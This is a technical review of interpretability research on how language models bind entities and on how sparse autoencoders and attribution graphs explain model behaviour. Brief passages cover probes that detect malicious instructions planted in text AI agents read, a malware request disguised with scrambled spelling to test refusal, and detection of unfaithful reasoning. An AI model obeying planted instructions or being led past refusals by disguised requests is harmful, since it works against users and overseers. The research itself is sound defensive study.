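Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested Llama-3-70B on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The counterfactual story swaps the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. When they did this in the late layers, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the answer.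 In the middle layers, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The positional account predicts this, since the copied activation would mean "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

### Three mechanisms and one intervention

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether the positional account still holds for longer lists. They compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the model stores at the last token just before it retrieves the answer. In the positional mechanism, the model stores the pair's position in the list. In the lexical mechanism, it stores the word from the question and uses it to find the word bound to it. In the reflexive mechanism, it stores a pointer to the answer itself.

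The model needs something like the reflexive mechanism because each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for a word whose activation contains that information. The same kind of search fails for "Who loves tea?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and the activation at "Tim" can't include anything about it. Instead, the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

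On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show which one a model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts for an interchange intervention. In their four-pair example, the two lists contain the same words in different combinations.

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
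| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copy the activation at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. The answer depends on what that activation contains:

| Mechanism | Content of the copied activation | Answer from the original list |
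|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | nothing relevant | tea |

Because there are four possible outcomes, the original list needs at least four pairs to give each its own answer.

"Pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual question, so the model might give it because the copied activation already contains the finished answer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to a word that does not occur in the original list, such as "cod". The model would still answer "cod" if the activation contained the finished answer, but not if it contained a pointer, because the list has no "cod" to point to. When they copied the activation at their chosen layer, the model did not answer "cod". When they copied it one layer later, the model did, which shows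 that it can name a word missing from the list. The activation at the chosen layer therefore held a pointer, and the result depends heavily on the choice of layer.

### Results with 20 groups

The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, often with three items each, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten.

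The positional mechanism dominated when the copied activation pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Most of the rest came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted, as if the model had only an approximate position for the group. The reflexive mechanism was stronger than the lexical one when the answer came first in its group and weaker when it came last, as the direction of attention would suggest.

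The researchers then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the predicted logit for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve around the positional group, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. The other two terms each raise the logit of a single group, with a weight that depends on which group it is. The researchers fitted the formula to the model's average output probabilities for different combinations of the three indices and tested it on combinations they had held out. They scored the match between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$ by

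$$1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r),\qquad r=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2. Identical distributions score 1 and distributions with no overlap score 0. The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B on the music task.

| Account | Answer first in group | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
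| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper reports the top row as 95 percent agreement with the model's next-token distribution. Each target distribution is an average over 150 interventions, so this does not mean the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers. The paper's main comparison is with the exact positional account, which averages 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. This comparison is rather harsh because the exact account puts all its probability on one group. A positional account that allows for some blurring averages about 0.76, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add roughly 0.19. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and for a second task, where the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

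### Separating the number of groups from length

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of three, so length alone could have weakened the positional mechanism. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list, using filler sentences that introduced nothing the model would need to track. The model processed each padded list much like the unpadded list with the same number of groups, rather than like the 20-group list, so the number of groups was the main cause.

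Much longer filler did have an effect. In another experiment, the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of open-ended text between neighbouring groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. The mixture of mechanisms in Gemma-2 2B stayed much the same until the prompts were about ten times their original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

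This experiment covered one model and one task, and the 0.95 score comes from prompts without filler. The longest prompts exceed Gemma-2's context window of 8,192 tokens, so the model itself may have had trouble with them. The filler contained nothing to track, so it made the prompts longer but not more compositional. A separate test with 12 ways of phrasing each group left the results unchanged, so they are unlikely to depend on one sentence pattern.

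### What the earlier inputs could not show

The earlier researchers also intervened on activations, and their results were correct for the prompts they tested, but those prompts had only two or three pairs. With so few pairs, the positional, lexical, reflexive and "no effect" outcomes can't all have different answers in the original list. There are also few or no middle positions, where the positional mechanism breaks down.

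In the story about beer and coffee, the lexical mechanism would have looked up the same character as before and answered "coffee", so the answer "beer" is evidence against it. The story doesn't rule out the reflexive mechanism, because a reflexive pointer to "tea" would have had no match in the original story. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the pointers referred to, the model fell back on the positional mechanism. New answer words can therefore make the positional mechanism look more dominant than it is.

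Feng and Steinhardt's experiment averages over many prompts, which has a similar effect. The averaging largely cancels out information about particular names and countries, leaving mainly information about order. Their result shows that changing the order information is enough to change the answer when there are two pairs, but it doesn't show that the model uses only order.

A tester can find uninformative prompt pairs before running the model by writing down the answer that each rival algorithm predicts for each pair, along with the answer expected if the intervention does nothing. If two of these answers are the same, the pair can't distinguish the explanations behind them. The tester then repeats the test with longer lists, because the correct algorithm for three items may be only part of the algorithm for 20.

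### Models that encode position differently

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position encoding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on token position. Many newer models are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers, with none in some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test with 20 items on 22 models. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models with standard RoPE, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine hybrid models. The positional share ranged from 65 percent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 percent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-4.

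These models also differ in size and training data, so the researchers compared three small models that differed only in their attention and position encoding. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in the model with RoPE and full attention in every layer. It was 0.40 in the model that kept RoPE in every layer but had half of its layers attend only to nearby text, and 0.14 in the model that also had no RoPE in the layers that attend to the whole text. Even the model with RoPE and full attention throughout gave more lexical answers (57 percent) than positional ones (18 percent) on the task they used. So position encoding changes the mixture of mechanisms but does not by itself determine which one dominates.

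The difference in mechanisms also suggested where each model would fail. A model that searches by content should have trouble when several items have similar content. Enouen and Galhotra tested this by giving each model four keys of four words each and asking for the value of one key. When the keys had no words in common, the RoPE model was right 97 percent of the time and the hybrid 88 percent. When the keys shared two words, the RoPE model's accuracy fell to 85 percent and the hybrid's to 57 percent. The hybrid was much better at tasks that required returning several values at once.

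### Pronouns, updated facts and embedded clauses

The lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* contain no pronouns, and nothing in them changes. Later work has tested both.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used short texts that introduce, for example, a technician as "they", then mention a customer as "she", and finally require a pronoun for the technician. The expected output is "they" if the model binds the pronoun to the person, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it follows the stereotype for the occupation. The researchers found evidence of all three mechanisms in the models' activations. A mixture of mechanisms accounted for 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behaviour, which no single mechanism explained. Such figures are easier to reach with only three possible answers than with 20 groups. The binding and stereotype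 mechanisms were also hard to separate, because an intervention trained to find one often worked about as well for the other.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested updated facts with prompts that described the contents of seven boxes and then put objects in, removed them or moved them. Probes at the last token gave little evidence that CodeLlama-13B updates its record of every box after each change. The probes were almost 90 percent accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in the question (chance is 50 percent), but less than 30 percent accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in (chance is about 12 percent). The model seems to gather the relevant facts only when it reaches the question. A linear probe could miss a record stored in some other form, but *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit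 for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion through interventions. After an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, the models it studied kept the original pairs and redirected the lookup when answering. Its main experiments used a single swap and one-token objects.

The model uses much the same positional information for an added object as for the initial description. For a removed object, Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the object itself and then becomes less likely to name it for any box. This shortcut always gave the right answer in the original dataset because every object occurred only once, so the researchers wrote prompts where it should fail. In one kind, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the prompt removes only the one in Box 0. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the pill 56 percent of the time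 and Llama-3.1 70B 27 percent of the time. Erasing the mark restored the pill to the answer in almost three quarters of these failures. When the prompt removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B failed 62 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1 70B almost never failed.

None of these studies varies how deeply clauses are embedded, so it is unclear whether a positional mechanism would count people or pairs of person and food. In "Pete, who met Ann, loves jam. Tim, who met Sue, loves pie", Tim is the third person but belongs to the second pair. One could ask the model what Tim loves, then copy the last activation into a run where the model is asked about Max in a plain list: Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and cod, Tim and tea, Sue and pie, Max and rice. The answer "jam" would mean that the model counts pairs, and "cod" that it counts people. The lexical mechanism predicts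 "tea", the reflexive mechanism "pie", and an intervention with no effect "rice".

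## Testing learned features and attribution graphs

The tests of entity binding compared mechanisms that researchers had already thought of. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs don't need a list of candidate variables, so they are supposed to help when nobody has a hypothesis yet. Both have done poorly in tests where the answer was known. In MIB, learned features were no better than raw neurons for locating variables, and neither features nor circuit tracing reliably helped on Pando's planted rules. The inputs in these tests were short, and more complex text can cause further problems.

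### How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$ in one step, then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, with one direction per feature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 such autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. In their version, $\sigma$ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero, and the loss is

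$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_0.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the number of active features, so that only a few of them describe each activation.

The dictionary has far more features than the activation has dimensions, because researchers think models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts must then overlap, which makes new combinations difficult. Suppose three concepts A, B and C have directions of length 1. A and C are perpendicular, but B has a dot product of 0.6 with A and 0.3 with C. A simple encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and counts the concept as present if the result is above 0.8. In training, A and C each occur only with B.

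| Concepts present | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| B and C (training) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A and C (new) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The encoder gets both training pairs right. On the new pair, the overlaps with A and C add up to 0.9, so the encoder wrongly counts B as present. A threshold of 1.1 for B would have worked for all three pairs, but nothing in training favours it over 0.8.

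The alternative is to solve for the feature strengths $h$ afresh on each input, given a dictionary $W$:

$$h^*=\arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\|x-Wh\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1.$$

FISTA, a standard algorithm for this, starts with every strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them all to reduce the error and shrinks them towards zero. On the new pair, A and C together account for the whole activation, so B ends up at zero. With only three concepts, an encoder could also learn weights that cancel the overlaps, but no fixed set of linear weights can cancel every overlap when there are more concepts than dimensions.

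### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran this kind of test on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of a few concept directions and had fewer dimensions than there were concepts. In training, the first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test, it appeared only with concepts from the second half, which had appeared in training but never alongside it. The researchers then trained a classifier on the features to predict whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5.

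FISTA's features with the true dictionary gave about 97 percent accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the task is solvable. But the features from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the features and updating the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92 percent on the new combinations, against 83 percent for the linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, the average correlation between its features and the true concepts was only about 0.3. More data helped in a smaller setting with 100 concepts, where 1,000 training examples raised this correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe in that setting, however many examples they had.

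Either the one-step encoder, as in the example above, or the dictionary could be at fault, since a sparse autoencoder differs from DL-FISTA in both. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary of a trained autoencoder and used FISTA to solve for the features, starting either from zero or from the autoencoder's output. Neither version helped much. The dictionary's directions were substantially wrong, so even a good solver could only break the activation into the wrong parts.

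They conclude that the dictionary is the main limitation. The three-concept example suggests one way a dictionary can go wrong. If A never occurs without B, representing the two together with a single direction takes one active feature instead of two, which lowers the loss. The experiment doesn't rule out errors from the encoder, though. One could measure how much accuracy the encoder loses by itself by training it to work with the correct dictionary.

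Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on two real language models. They trained classifiers on each method's features for eight text datasets, including reviews, news and short biographies. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 92.21 | 94.63 |
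| DL-FISTA features | 92.38 | 95.79 |

DL-FISTA beat the sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets in Gemma, but its lead over the raw activations was less than 0.2 points in both models. These results don't measure performance on new combinations of concepts, because the training and test texts were of the same kind. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

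Their synthetic composition is also much simpler than composition in a sentence. The activation is a sum, so it depends only on which concepts are present and how strongly. If the concepts are "guard", "thief" and "saw", then "the guard saw the thief" and "the thief saw the guard" are the same input. Telling them apart would require further concepts, such as "guard as subject". Also, no concept reverses the effect of another, as "never" does in "never fails". A method that fails on new sums will probably have trouble with new sentences too, but success on the sums would not show that it can handle grammar.

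A more realistic test would leave the language model unchanged and remove every sentence with a negated statement about food from the autoencoder's training text, while keeping other negations and other statements about food. One could then compare the resulting autoencoder's features on "The soup is not hot" with those of an autoencoder trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

### Features at later positions

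The other problem is length, because reconstruction error changes over a sequence. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it was essentially flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For the full activation, which adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, it kept rising but gradually levelled off.

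A 13-word template therefore tests an autoencoder where reconstruction is unusually easy. The error did not jump later in the evaluation sequences, but these had only 1,024 tokens, about one eightieth the length of the average agent request in October 2026. A low average error can also hide the loss of one important feature, such as the one that represents negation.

A standard autoencoder also processes each token separately, so it can detect earlier information only if the current activation still contains it. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that activations do retain some earlier information. After a feature became active, later activations still pointed partly in its direction, and this effect faded at very different rates for different features. The effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated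 documents, which suggests that it partly reflects the topic of the whole text.

They therefore gave each feature $j$ a memory. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is its strength at token $t$, the autoencoder reconstructs the activation from

$$h_j^{(t)}=\rho_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\rho_j)a_j^{(t)},$$

where training sets the persistence $\rho_j$ between 0 and 0.999. A feature with $\rho_j=0.9$ retains about half a percent of an earlier contribution after 50 tokens. One with $\rho_j=0.999$ retains 70 percent after 350 tokens. Most features turned out to be fast. On Gemma-2-2B, this autoencoder explained 73 percent of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard one.

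Luo and colleagues tested the features on records of AI agents that had read a document or message, some of which contained a malicious instruction. They trained a probe on the features at the end of that text and applied it unchanged to positions up to 350 tokens later. The probe read one position at a time, so the pooling problem in the Gemini tests could not affect its results. Standard and fast features detected the instruction best at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. The slowest 1 percent of features retained a clearer signal, even beyond 256 tokens, the length of the training sequences.

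Part of this success comes from the method. The memory keeps earlier information whether or not the language model still has it, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model retains the instruction. Pushing the model's activations along the slow features' directions changed its answer about whether an attack had occurred more than doing the same with other features. This shows that the directions can influence the answer, but not that the model was using them before the intervention.

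The memory also can't record how concepts were combined. Each feature carries forward only its own past strength, so if "guard" and "thief" are both slow features, the two sentences about them produce nearly the same memory. Slow features are better suited to tracking a topic or a warning sign than who did what. They were also harder to describe, since automatic descriptions predicted their behaviour less well than that of fast features.

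### From features to an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version of the attribution graph that most later work builds on. They applied it in five steps to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the activation at one layer and help reconstruct the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones.
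2. They run the model on a prompt and replace each MLP's output with its reconstruction. An error term makes up the difference, so that the final output is exactly the same.
3. They hold the attention patterns, and the scaling factors of the rescaling steps, at their values from this run. The effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear.
4. They compute the weight of each edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ as $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between the two. A target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
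5. They remove the features and edges with little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent.

The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could produce the same output in a different way. The researchers therefore ablated features in the original model and measured the effect on other features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the ones the graph predicted. The resulting changes in the two models were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

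Another limitation for compositional text is that the graph includes only active features. If "not" in "The key is not in the drawer" works by switching off a feature that would have favoured "drawer", that feature will be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this in another task by pairing prompts about known and unknown people and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The same comparison would work for a sentence and its negation.

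Second, error terms can have most of the influence when the text is unusual. These terms have no inputs in the graph, so the explanation stops there. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Error terms made up almost everything on the disguised words, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

### Attention between clauses

Holding the attention patterns fixed is a bigger problem for text with several clauses. An attention head's output at position $t$ is

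$$\sum_s \alpha_{ts}\,OV x_s,$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$, and the matrices $V$ and $O$ determine what the head copies from there. With $\alpha$ fixed, the graph can show what moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there.

Consider two sentences from the grid of lengths and structures:

- Anna thanked Paul, who then left. The person who then left was (Paul)
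- Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who then left was (Anna)

Suppose "who" and "and" affect the answer only by determining which name the model attends to. The first graph will then have an edge from "Paul" to the answer "Paul", and the second an edge from "Anna" to the answer "Anna". Both graphs are correct, but neither explains the answer, because neither has an edge from "who" or "and" to the answer.

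Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in simpler prompts. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, followed by another that broke off at "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph connected this answer to the earlier "Sally" without showing that the model had looked for a name that followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model knew that B, 1945, was correct. The researchers say they focused on cases where attention was not the main issue, and that in many others the omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

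If both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, researchers can check for this problem before interpreting any graphs by copying only the attention patterns from the "and" run into the "who" run. If the answer changes from "Paul" to "Anna", the difference between the sentences lies in where the model attends, and a graph with fixed attention patterns can't explain it. If the answer stays the same, the difference probably lies in the information that attention carries, which the graph can show.

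### Prompt length and reading effort

Attribution graphs also become very large. In the biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token. At that rate, a 13-token prompt would have about 3,000 active features and up to 4.7 million possible edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues also observe that even short prompts can have millions of edges. An agent request of 86,200 tokens would have about 20 million active features and up to 200 trillion possible edges. Pruning shrinks the graphs, but a pruned graph of a short prompt often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of edges.

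Reading the graphs also takes time. Anthropic, which developed the method, said in its summary of the research that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. It said the method would have to improve to handle the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning.

The best-known success rate in this work measures how well a replacement model imitates the original, not how often a graph gives a useful explanation. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with its MLPs fully replaced and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The published examples can't show how often graphs give useful explanations either, because the researchers selected them partly for being suitable.

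Later work has found ways to reduce the amount of reading required. For instance, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing only to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. This leaves fewer outputs to explain, but each selected token can still depend on all the text before it.

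### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the activations at the query and key positions. If a sparse autoencoder writes these as sums of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

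$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\,u_i^\top W_{QK}v_j+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term measures how much one feature at the query and one at the key together raise or lower the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to features on the word "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the keys of the important heads, which made up 3 to 10 percent of all heads, the model began to suggest other typical names for aunts. They needed to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

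On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer to that option. But error terms hid how the model had identified 1945 as correct, so the explanation was incomplete.

This method explains attention scores, not the final attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across all positions, so the position that gets the most attention in a short text may get less in a longer one where another position scores higher. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. There are also many feature pairs to consider, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

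The features also can't fully account for rotary position encoding, which all nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use, because it affects attention scores without adding anything to the activations. The researchers also left open how the model chooses the most recent title when a text mentions several people with titles. A list of 20 similar groups raises the same kind of question, so the method's success with one aunt is limited evidence that it would work on longer texts.

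Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead split the query-key space into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret, including parts related to binding. A head's score is high when the query and key align within one of these parts. Fewer parts would mean fewer pairs to read. But many studies still leave attention out. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the Circuit Tracer library to explain what probes detect, treats attention as constant when it calculates its graphs.

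### Models with sparse attention

One can train a model to use fewer attention connections rather than explain attention that involves many heads and positions. Draye and colleagues did this after ordinary training, then built an attribution graph for a short prompt about opposites, in which the model must answer "small" after reading "large". In the sparse model, five query-key pairs in the late layers carried 80 percent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer. All five moved information directly from one earlier token to the last token.

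With only five pairs to examine, the researchers could also trace why the model attended to that position. Features of both "opposite" and "large" affected the keys, while the queries depended mainly on features at the last token. The same analysis of the original model took more computation and gave a much more complicated circuit.

The simpler explanation applies to the retrained sparse model, which may compute the answer differently from the original even if it is equally accurate. Running the same interventions on both models would help check this. If copying the attention patterns between the "who" and "and" sentences changes the answer in the sparse model but not in the original, the retraining has changed how the model handles the clause. It would also be useful to repeat the comparison with filler text before the sentences, because five connections between nearby words in a short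 prompt don't show how many the model needs when the relevant clause is a thousand tokens away.

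## What a benchmark must show before a method is called reliable

"This method works on long inputs" is too vague to test, because nobody has said which result would count against it. A checkable claim names the method, the models, the inputs, the acceptable error and the use. Here is an invented example:

> Method M, rerun on each contract, finds the clauses that affected model X's answer. On contracts of up to 5,000 words, with or without negated clauses, it misses fewer than 10 percent of those clauses and wrongly names fewer than 10 percent of the others. A reviewer can use it to decide which clauses to reread.

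A tester can check this by changing the meaning of one clause at a time and observing whether the model's answer changes.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible test result would show it is wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike the original ones. It should also be predictive, meaning that it can be used to forecast how the model will behave under new conditions. They assessed sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps, and models that route their predictions through human-labelled concepts, and judged that none of these families of methods met all three criteria. These are overall judgements, not measured scores, and some are debatable. They rate probing as reproducible, for example, although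 truth probes transferred very poorly from short conversations to longer ones.

A claim's wording also has to match the experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that evidence that changing a model's activations makes it refuse the tested prompts does not show that the change works on new ones. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the experiments established. One common pattern was to describe results from a single kind of input as if they held generally. They attribute this mostly to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

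### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the levels of complexity in advance | Picking the levels where the method happens to do well |
| Hold some combinations out of development | Mistaking a shortcut for a general explanation |
| Run both transfer and re-application tests | Trusting an old explanation because the method can find good new ones, or the reverse |
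| Report the model's accuracy at each level | Blaming the method when the model is guessing |
| Include simple baselines and randomised models | Crediting the method with what the data or a simpler tool provides |
| Derive the success bar from the use | Treating "better than chance" as good enough |
| Measure both kinds of error | Rewarding a method that names everything or nothing |
| Report every level, including the worst | Hiding a failure in an average |

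### Levels, settings and held-out combinations

*External Validity*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online framework for judging circuit claims, requires that an effect shrink by at most 30 percent on new prompts, across at least two variants. The tester still chooses the variants. In Qwen, circuits for the box task transferred less well between boxes farther apart in the list, so a tester who tried the first box's circuit only on the next two boxes might have missed its failure on the last one.

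A benchmark must also fix the settings of the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the name circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all from published code. The settings included how to score connections, what to replace ablated activations with and how to measure success. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28.5 percent) to late layers.

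Part of this disagreement is about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed. Standardising the most influential setting, the success measure, reduced the original figure only to 59.4 percent. In their paper on the circuit-analysis toolkit *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) also note that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A benchmark should therefore fix its settings before the test and, where several are defensible, report the results under each.

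Mahale published the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes registering a prediction before anyone generates the test data, which also prevents the tester from writing prompts to suit the method.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows why some combinations have to be held out. If every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for every doctor is also active for every man, so "doctor" and "male" describe it equally well. Only an example with one property but not the other, such as a female doctor or a male nurse, can show which description is correct.

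In the contract example, developers could develop the method on long contracts without negated clauses and short contracts with them, and save long contracts with negated clauses for the final test. The saved contracts must stay out of every development decision, such as choosing a layer or a threshold, not just out of training. Otherwise, they no longer test a new combination.

### Old explanations, new explanations and the model's own accuracy

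A benchmark needs both the transfer and the re-application test, because a method can pass either one and fail the other.

When a test finds no difference, researchers should also report how large a difference it could have missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for their copying circuits. Their transfer test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending on the model, for circuits tested on the frequency band they came from. It could easily have missed smaller advantages.

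Each level's score should appear with the model's accuracy and the number of items left after the competence filter, because filtering can change what the benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark starts with equal numbers of short and long prompts, and the filter removes 5 percent of the short ones and 60 percent of the long ones. Short prompts then make up 70 percent of the remainder. Mahale reported a similar imbalance among combinations of settings. A rule for selecting circuits discarded 0.3 percent of the combinations that used one success measure and 77.9 percent of those that used another, so one of the four measures accounted for 52 percent of the remaining combinations instead of the planned 25 percent.

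### Baselines that should fail

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. The training inputs included the database's table and column names for one copy but not for the other. They then tested whether each copy used these names through a consistent internal mechanism. The first copy passed on 76 percent of prompts, but the second passed on 59 percent, which makes the first result less convincing.

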